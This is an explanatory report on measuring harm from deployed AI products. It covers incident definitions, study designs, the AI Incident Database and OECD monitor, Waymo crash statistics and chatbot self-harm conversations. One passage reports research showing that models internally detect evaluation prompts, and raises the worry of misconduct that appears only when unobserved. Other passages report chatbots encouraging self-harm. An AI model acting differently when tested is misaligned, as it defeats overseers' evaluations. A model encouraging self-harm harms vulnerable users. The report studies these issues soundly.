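# Harms from deployed AI products: what the evidence shows, what is missing, and the case for close monitoring

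## What counts as harm from an AI product, and as evidence of it

A deployed AI product is an AI system that the public, a business or a government is using, rather than one its developer is still testing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. Others score credit applications, sort patients in emergency departments or choose what appears in a news feed. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

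Some people who use AI products come to harm, and the products may be responsible for some of that harm. Post-deployment monitoring is meant to find out how much. It is the systematic collection and analysis of data on how an AI product behaves and affects people once it is in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether a system still works to its large-scale effects on people, and describes the methods and even the vocabulary as nascent.

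### Harm, incident and hazard

Harm is the bad outcome itself, such as an injury, a financial loss or a breach of someone's rights. Two definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, are a common starting point for classifying events that lead to harm or could do so. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health (including mental health), the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

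In a hypothetical case, a man with a fever asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take. He mentions that he is already taking a cold remedy, which contains the same drug, and the chatbot tells him to take the full daily dose on top of it. If he ignores the advice, the event is a hazard. If he follows it and suffers no injury, it is a near miss, which the OECD also counts as a hazard. If he follows it and damages his liver, the event is an incident and the liver damage is the harm.

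"Leads to" is a causal claim, which usually hasn't been tested when somebody files a report. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, therefore requires only "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. In practice, an incident is a recorded event in which somebody alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists possible links between the system and the event, including direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and user error. The man's overdose would fall under direct cause if the chatbot got the arithmetic wrong, and under user error if he had typed in the wrong medicine.

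*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database includes them, but the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" does not. Two bodies could therefore monitor the same products over the same month, publish different totals, and both be correct.

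### Six questions

People who argue about whether an AI product is harmful are often trying to answer different questions. Six questions come up repeatedly, and each needs a different kind of study. The list below runs from the easiest to answer to the hardest.

| Question | Study design | What researchers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system produce a harmful output? | Vignette study | Replies to scripted messages, with a correct answer |
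| Has anyone reported harm after use? | Case report | Nothing; the report describes one person |
| How often does the harm happen? | Survey | Harmful events, with the number of opportunities for them |
| Do users fare worse than non-users? | Cohort study | Users, with non-users over the same period |
| Does the product cause the difference? | Randomised trial | Two groups that chance has divided |
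| Is the net effect on the population bad once benefits count too? | Population statistics | A whole population, at different times or levels of use |

The easiest question to answer is whether the chatbot can give dangerous dosage advice at all. In a vignette study, researchers send scripted messages to a chatbot and grade its replies, so no real user is affected. Suppose they write 500 messages about painkillers, and the chatbot recommends more than the safe maximum in 15 of its replies. This shows that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, but the 3% rate may not hold for real users, who may send easier questions or much more confusing ones.

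A doctor who treats the man with the damaged liver can go further and publish a case report with his blood tests and the saved conversation. The report documents a real patient whose injury came after the advice. It doesn't show how many similar cases there are, or whether this man would have taken too much anyway.

To say how often something happens, one needs a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It may be a number of people, conversations, decisions or miles, and the harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by it. Suppose a survey reaches 20,000 adults, of whom 4,000 asked a chatbot about a dose in the past year, and 10 of those 4,000 then needed treatment for an overdose. The harm rate is 2.5 per 1,000 people who asked. Divide the same 10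 by everyone in the survey and it drops to 0.5 per 1,000. To keep the choice of denominator in plain sight, Mengesha and colleagues have analysts fill in a template that names the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the timeframe. Here it would read: among adults who ask a chatbot about a dose, how many need treatment for an overdose per year? (A survey will still miss anyone whom the overdose killed.)

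A rising count of incidents is hard to interpret without a denominator, because the count depends on the harm rate, how much people use the product, and how readily they report harm. If reports of overdoses double while questions about dosage triple, and people report as readily as before, the harm rate per question has fallen by a third.

To judge whether ten overdoses among 4,000 users of an AI product is a high number, we need the background rate, which is how often overdoses occur among comparable people whether or not they use the product. A cohort study follows users and non-users over time and counts the outcome in both groups. It might find 2.5 overdoses per 1,000 users and 1.3 per 1,000 non-users who read the medicine's leaflet instead. A company's usage logs can't provide this comparison because they cover only its customers. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh,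 McCormick and colleagues, 2026) likens research that relies on such logs to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone.

Users in this example overdose almost twice as often as non-users, but the chatbot may not be the cause. Suppose that people with chronic pain overdose at a rate of 4 per 1,000 and everyone else at 1 per 1,000, wherever they get their advice. If half of the chatbot's users have chronic pain but only a tenth of non-users do, the overall rates are 2.5 per 1,000 for users and 1.3 for non-users. The entire gap would then exist even if the chatbot changed nobody's behaviour. This is called confounding: a third factor, here chronic pain, makes people more likely both to use the product and to have the bad outcome.

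Researchers can correct for confounding by comparing similar people, but only for factors they measured. Parikh and colleagues sketch a cohort study of chatbot use and depression in teenagers. It would start with teenagers who have no diagnosis, follow them for a year and adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. They still list selection as a problem, because teenagers prone to depression may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. They also note that the chatbot will change between measurements.

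Cohort studies still have value. Much of what people know about tobacco came from them, because nobody could assign people to smoke. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) draws on that precedent to propose cohort studies of AI agents. Its account of their limits is roughly right in saying that such studies yield frequencies and associations, and support causal estimates only under further assumptions.

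Saying that the chatbot caused the man's liver damage means that he would have been fine without it. What would have happened to the same people without the product is called the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it for a single person. A randomised trial estimates it for groups by assigning people at random to use the chatbot or look the dose up some other way. The two groups then tend to have roughly equal shares of people with chronic pain, and of people with any other trait, including traits that nobody measured.

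In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK. They gave participants medical scenarios written by doctors and randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The group without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do next, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Because assignment was random, the chatbots are the likely cause of the worse diagnoses. But the participants were imagining an illness, so the trial measured their decisions, not their health. A dosage trial would probably also have to use imagined cases and record the dose people choose, because too few real liver injuries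 would occur in a trial of ordinary size.

A good trial weighs harm against benefit for its participants and the outcome it measures, but the balance across a whole country can be different. The chatbot may prevent overdoses among people who would never join a trial and would otherwise have guessed at a dose, and it may spare others an unnecessary night in an emergency department. Its mistakes can also affect people who never use it, such as a user's children. Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

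To measure effects on the whole population, researchers would look at something like national hospital admissions for paracetamol poisoning as chatbots spread, or just before and after a company changed its safety filters for everyone at once. Such figures are noisy because many other things change in the same years, and a flat total can hide harm to one group that is offset by benefit to another. Even with perfect figures, someone would still have to judge how many avoided hospital visits make up for one case of liver damage.

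### Why tests before release only measure outputs

Developers now commonly test their systems before release, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the first-order effects of AI, its immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks measure first-order effects. A benchmark of dosage questions is in effect a large vignette study. It can show that the chatbot gives bad advice, but not how that advice affects users, because it involves no users. Benchmarks also fall short as a guide to outputs in real use, for several reasons.

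Controlled tests can miss failures because real use brings purposes and attacks that testers did not think of. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors including unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

As Rao and colleagues note, an AI system can also respond differently to the same input, so a chatbot that gets a dose right once may get it wrong the next time. Small changes in wording can change the answer too. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

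The biggest gap seems to come from the users. When Bean and colleagues gave the full written scenarios directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Often the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't pick it up. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor simulated patients played by another language model predicted these results. The models tested are well behind today's, and newer ones may be better at drawing the missing details out of people. The trial is worth repeating with them, because a higher benchmark score would not show whether they are.

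Some models carry an internal signal of whether a prompt comes from a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, on prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator. They then used the difference to sort ordinary conversations from benchmark questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect sorting, every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. At least 93.9% of the models' written replies contained no hint of this signal.

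This result is easy to over-read, because benchmark questions differ from everyday chat in many ways and a model can detect the difference without behaving any better under test. But the worry that models behave differently when tested has already had practical effects. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because its output referred to being evaluated too often for the results to be reliable. Test detection matters most for misconduct that would appear only when nobody seems to be checking. For plain dosage errors, the absence of real users from tests probably matters more.

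### "No evidence of harm" and "evidence of no harm"

The statement "There is no evidence that this product harms people" may be true because nobody has looked or because a study able to detect the harm did not find it, and only the second is evidence of no harm.

Many studies look for harm, but not thoroughly enough to rule it out. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. If a trial reports "no significant difference" between chatbot users and leaflet readers, the chatbot may be harmless, or the trial may have enrolled too few people to detect the harm. According to *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions*, the same ambiguity has held back medical research on short counselling sessions for drinkers.

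Finding no cases among *n* people is compatible with any true rate from zero to roughly 3/*n*, as *Missing data as data* sets out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A study that finds no overdoses among 600 chatbot users therefore rules out only rates above 5 per 1,000. At the invented rate of 2.5 per 1,000, such a study would find no overdoses more than a fifth of the time. Finding none among 30,000 users would lower the upper limit to 1 in 10,000, provided the researchers would have heard about any overdose that happened.

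Halsey recommends methods such as equivalence testing to get positive evidence of no harm. Researchers decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, say one extra overdose per 10,000 users, and then check whether the data exclude a difference that large. The study also has to measure the right outcome for long enough, because a week of follow-up reveals little about a harm that takes a year to develop.

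When nobody has the data needed to estimate how often a harm occurs, the rate should be reported as unknown. In Mengesha and colleagues' method, the analyst declines to give an estimate if the experts' plausible range for a harm spans more than a factor of 100, and that refusal is treated as a finding.

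## Counting reported incidents

Most public counts of harm from AI products come from databases of news stories. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which human editors run, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is largely automatic. A third, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, works much like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit news reports, editors review them, and anyone can use the data for free. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed only the AI Incident Database because its data were easier to work with, and considered its contents otherwise representative of both.

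### How a news story becomes an entry

Work on the AI Incident Database began in late 2018, according to McGregor's *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). The aviation industry had long kept shared records of its accidents, but AI had nothing similar. The database relies on people to send in articles about harms, and most contributors submit what they happen to read rather than search for incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 submissions and anonymous contributors had made another 934.

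An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. The current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, some harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors don't investigate this themselves, which is why so many incident titles contain "allegedly" or "reportedly".

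The case in the previous section, in which a man followed a chatbot's advice on paracetamol and damaged his liver, should qualify as an incident if a local newspaper covers it. If he had ignored the advice, editors would usually file the story as an "issue", their term for a potential harm, or leave it out. If a pharmacist had stopped him just before he took the pills, the case could count as near harm, because something outside the system prevented the injury. It usually wouldn't count as near harm if the chatbot's own safety filter had caught the mistake. Under the guide, editors should also leave out routine outages, even when thousands of users complain, and most errors confined to tests.

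To avoid counting the same event twice, editors distinguish between a report (a source document) and an incident (the event it describes). If the man sues a year later, an article about the lawsuit becomes a second report under the existing incident number, and the incident keeps the date of the overdose. If a second man overdoses on the same chatbot's advice, the editor can record that event as a "variant" of the first incident (same system, similar causes, similar harm), or give it its own number if merging the two would hide something important. Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which product was involved.

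The OECD monitor starts from a much larger pile of news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into "events". The monitor retrieves those with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, reads summaries of the rest and labels each as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
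3. The models repeat the exercise on the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of the three articles about a supposed incident describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a title and summary and to fill in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

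The OECD says in one place that it records around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records 30. It does not verify the articles, and its description does not mention a person checking the entries.

The monitor is weakest on stories that develop slowly. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The lawsuit over the man's liver would probably become a second entry, and the verdict a third, unless the last step caught the duplicates.

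The monitor also includes stories that the AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject. One entry from September 2026 is about a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. Another, about funding for AI-enabled weapons, is labeled a hazard in the machine-written explanation on the OECD site.

### Yearly counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Yearly totals were under 100 until 2022. TechRound (2026) reports 346 incidents for 2025, based on a count of the same database by the news site Cybernews, and says deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) were the most common type. The totals probably differ because Stanford HAI and Cybernews counted at different times. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, and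 Stanford HAI warns that its totals may not match the live database.

No full-year figure for 2026 is available yet, but the database's periodic summaries suggest that the pace is still rising. Editors added 148 incident numbers from May to July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). An earlier roundup by Atherton reported 108 from November 2025 to January 2026, and the range of numbers Atherton listed implies 101 in the three months before that. These figures count entries by when editors created them, which may be long after the event.

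The OECD monitor lists far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database has for all of 2025, and an average of 326 a month over six months. Those figures exclude hazards; with hazards included, the OECD site listed about 17,048 entries by September 2026.

Both databases show a sharp increase, as Stanford HAI observes, but the second only weakly confirms the first because both depend on what the press covers. In November 2024, the OECD also switched from traditional machine learning to the language models described above, and it then began relabelling its older entries. Until the relabelling is complete, a chart spanning the switch will partly reflect the change in method.

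The OECD notes that incidents have meanwhile fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful check on the raw count, but it can't show that AI products are getting safer, because the share is measured against news about AI rather than use of AI. A year with many product launches and stock market stories would lower the share even if every product harmed its users as often as before.

### One search, two databases

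A search that Mengesha and colleagues ran in both databases shows how much the choice of database matters. They looked for cases in which a US user sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. A language model picked out the entries that fitted the whole description, and the researchers then examined their contents.

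| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: full matches | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: full matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, after removing duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 |

Most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 were stories about acts of self-harm, stories about the resulting lawsuits, or articles about a general pattern, which the researchers call composite narratives. After they removed the composites and repeats, three cases remained, one of them a murder-suicide. The AI Incident Database's 12 matches were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests in which no real user was at risk, and three composites.

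In 2025, the AI Incident Database had twice as many individual cases as the OECD monitor, even though the OECD monitor had over six times as many raw matches. Raw matches rose sixfold in one database and almost tenfold in the other, while individual cases tripled in both. The numbers are so small that the matching increase in individual cases could easily be luck.

Counting entries also hides how many people each one represents. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that the 12 matches from the AI Incident Database represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two composites, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. The OpenAI figure is a poor measure of harm because it covers people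 who may be at risk, many of whom may have received a good reply.

Other entries each cover many victims. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children ended up in foster care and the government resigned. The whole affair is one incident in the database. A US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes is also one incident, because the reports lacked the details editors needed to separate the crashes. A single crash with better press coverage counts as one incident too.

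If the editors split such entries, it isn't obvious where they should stop. Paeth and colleagues point to Russian disinformation campaigns, which consist of many small acts that journalists describe together. The database has entries for whole campaigns and a separate one for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The 2026 guide allows this overlap where both records are useful. The overlap suits people searching the archive, but anyone adding up entries may count the same act twice.

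It is also unclear when diffuse harms count as incidents. Paeth and colleagues write that editors chose to include some harms to society as a whole, such as YouTube recommending election fraud videos to people who already doubted the result. The 2026 guide classifies studies of a general pattern as issues when they identify no specific events. By that standard, at least the three safety tests among the self-harm matches look more like issues than incidents.

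### What the news leaves out

Before a harm reaches one of these databases, somebody has to notice it, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and tell someone who will publish it. The database then has to pick up the story, and the story has to fit its definition. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six stages as a funnel whose losses multiply. If half the cases at each stage got through, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between kinds of harm.

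A shocking reply from a chatbot in the United States has a good chance of being counted as an incident, especially if it goes viral and the company apologises. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

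Language is a large part of the coverage gap in the AI Incident Database, whose reports Richards and colleagues found to be almost exclusively in English. The OECD monitor collects news in several languages, which should help, but it still misses harms that no news outlet reported.

The contents of the AI Incident Database also depend on the interests of a few people. A handful of contributors, the most prolific of them current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each, while most have submitted one. Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found seven about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They suspect that police technology features so heavily partly because a small team of editors submitted many of the reports. One prolific contributor described searching for more articles on an incident until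 new ones stopped adding anything interesting or time ran out. The number of reports attached to an incident is therefore a bad measure of how much attention it received.

Harms at work are especially easy to miss. Scheduling software might, for example, give some warehouse staff slightly fewer hours each week than their colleagues. The staff may not know that software sets the rota, and the employer holds the records. Even if a reporter found out, there may be no specific event or traceable series of events, which the AI Incident Database requires. Missing press coverage is therefore only part of the reason such harms go uncounted, because the admission rule also makes crashes easier to record than slow losses. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database may under-represent harms inside private organisations and those that unfold "as ordinary administration".

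These biases would matter less for trends if they stayed constant, but press interest changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's stories into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share may mean that a problem has eased, or that editors have lost interest in it. The first crash of a new kind of vehicle is widely reported, but later ones may not be. Coverage can also rise after a prominent lawsuit, as reporters look for similar cases and families realise that theirs might be one.

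The companies involved could fill in many of the missing details, but they rarely do. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports as public responses from whoever built or deployed the system. Richards and colleagues read all 163 reports with that tag, which covered 48 incidents, and judged that 97% didn't meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims or politicians. Others contained a comment that a journalist had extracted from the company, often blaming a supplier or the user. Only five were official statements volunteered by the company, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a report on a security robot that collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. Even these did not explain what the company had learned or what it would do differently.

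McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would run their own incident collections and share the data. After eight years, this mostly hasn't happened, and McGregor blames the law more than indifference. A claimant's lawyer would want a frank written account of how a product hurt someone, and courts are increasingly willing to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits pending.

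### What the databases can establish

The databases are still useful for finding out whether a kind of harm happens at all. Before anyone had measured how common voice-cloning scams were, a well-documented case was enough to show that criminals could fool a parent with a copy of a child's voice. In one entry that Richards and colleagues describe, the caller posed as both the son and his lawyer and asked two Canadians for legal fees. A bank or phone company can learn what to look for from a single case like this. An entry is only as reliable as the reports behind it, so anyone relying on one should read them.

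An entry can also suggest how a harm came about, though usually only in outline. Critics of the AI Incident Database complain that news stories lack the technical detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a mistake, and Richards and colleagues agree that this keeps the database from fulfilling its original purpose. They cite a study that identified 24 sources of risk behind the first pedestrian death in an autonomous vehicle crash, but its author had public reports from official investigators, which don't exist for most incidents. Richards and colleagues think the database is better suited to studying what happens after a failure, including who apologises, who investigates and whose complaints get no result.

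Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most harms. This seems right for individual cases but too generous for raw matches, since 77 of them yielded only three individual cases. In the self-harm search, the safest lower bound for 2025 is the six individual cases in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor's three can't be added, since they may involve the same people. The six are allegations, because nobody has established that the chatbot made the difference in each case. The true figure may be far higher. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from company data that chatbots mishandled conversations about self-harm millions of times that year.

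The editors of the AI Incident Database know about these problems and have written about most of them. Paeth and colleagues defend the database by arguing that uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity and shouldn't stop it in AI. Better rules would not remove the uncertainty. Even if the law forced companies to report everything, some would have lost the relevant logs, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the AI. McGregor adds that without a shared record of failures, every product team starts from zero.

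This is a good argument for keeping the records, but the comparison with aviation makes them seem more thorough than they are. Aviation databases contain the findings of specialist investigators, whereas an AI incident database mostly contains what a reporter could find out. The editors, Atherton and McGregor, call the database a map of documented events and warn researchers against treating it as a census.

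They give similar advice about ranking companies. A company may have many entries because its products are dangerous, because it sells many products, or because editors once applied its tag too freely. When editors merge two names for the same company, its total can rise suddenly without any new incidents.

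## Estimating how often harm occurs

The three factors behind a count of incidents multiply together:

reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicine doses in one year and 20 million in the next, with the following (invented) results.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses (exposure) | 10 million | 20 million | × 2 |
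| Overdoses per million questions (harm rate) | 20 | 15 | × 0.75 |
| Overdoses | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share of overdoses reported | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

Overdose reports have tripled because people are asking the chatbot twice as many questions and reporting twice as large a share of the overdoses. Each question is now a quarter less likely to end in an overdose, but the number of patients treated in hospitals still rose from 200 to 300.

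Changes in reporting can distort the trend even after an analyst divides reports by exposure. When reports triple and questions double, reports per question rise by 50%. This means the chatbot has become 50% more dangerous per question if people reported the same share of overdoses in both years. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute levels because a constant bias cancels out when one year is divided by another. A database that catches 5% of cases every year therefore gives the correct trend, but if it catches 5% one year and 10% the next, reports will double even when the number of cases stays the same.

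### Driverless cars

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls driverless cars the one area of AI that mostly avoids the problem of a missing denominator. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure. (Santoro, a professor of management, advises the project behind the paper by Mengesha and colleagues.)

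The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, studied federal crash reports on driverless cars. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage and other companies do not, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to figures Waymo (2026) announced in September. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

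| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars were therefore in about 180 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,020 predicted by the benchmark. Most of the disagreement is about that benchmark.

People don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers, and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human benchmark for injury crashes would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, so its advantage in those categories doesn't depend on this assumption.

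Location matters more. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes more than three times as often per mile as those in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human figures by where its own cars drive, down to areas within a city. People also crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers in an area, including those who are drunk, tired or in old cars with few safety features. This is the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis would change a city's crash rate if they replaced average driving. A careful, sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi might prefer a comparison with careful, sober drivers, or with taxi drivers. Waymo agrees that these comparisons would be useful but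 says that nobody publishes the necessary mileage.

Comparisons of crash rates can mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts how often its own vehicles crash, so the fair comparison is with 3.3. Using 1.9 would overstate the robotaxis' relative crash rate by about 70%.

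The IIHS study is a useful check because the institute built its own comparison. It began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. The researchers removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They assumed a crash would have been reported if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

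Only 22% of the crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though IIHS notes that the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but that figure leaves out crashes without injuries, covers an additional 18 months and uses a different benchmark.

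The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so their injury rate would be lower even if they drove no better than humans. The lack of freeway driving seems too small a factor to explain a 68% gap in crashes of all kinds, and empty cars can't explain that gap because they lower the number of injuries, not crashes. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, but it is less clear whether they crash less than a good driver.

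The trend over time is harder to interpret than the comparison with humans. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 crash reports for all US driverless cars in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that annual mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. But IIHS points out that NHTSA changed its reporting rule in 2025. Before the change, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Some of the fall may therefore come from companies reporting fewer scrapes rather than from better driving.

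### When there are several possible denominators

Outside transport, it is often unclear what to count as an opportunity for harm. Santoro gives the example of hospital AI, which might flag a possible infection or recommend a treatment. The denominator could be every output of the software, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, or every patient visit while the software is running.

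A hospital's software might produce a million outputs, with clinicians responding to 20,000 of them, while 5,000 patients pass through. If ten of those patients are harmed, the harm rate is 10 per million outputs, 0.5 per 1,000 clinician decisions or 2 per 1,000 patients. All three rates are correct, but a supplier would probably prefer to advertise the first because it is the lowest. Santoro thinks hospitals could count the decisions if their record systems logged them, which most currently don't.

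Surveys suggest that nearly all large US employers use software to track job applicants, but nobody has to disclose how many applicants the software screened or rejected.

Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, so that an average can't hide a group that is doing worse.

### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate for a harm that is much harder to measure than car crashes. Their monitoring question, which follows their four-part template and also guided their database search, asks how many conversations per year involve a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages them or fails to discourage them. They count conversations rather than people, and they count a bad reply as harm whatever the user does next.

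The researchers then looked for the best evidence, which they rank in four tiers. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as the crash filings. Tier 2 is an estimate from partial sources, and tier 3 is a range that experts consider plausible. In tier 4, the analyst declines to give an estimate. Each answer combines evidence on harm with evidence on exposure, and is only as reliable as the weaker of the two.

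Nobody publishes the number of conversations about self-harm, so the researchers could not make a tier 1 estimate. They instead based a tier 2 estimate on figures that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the share of users and messages that show signs of three kinds of trouble. It also compares an updated version of the GPT-5 model with older ones.

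| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis or mania | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies on hard cases, compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. One person can be counted in more than one column.

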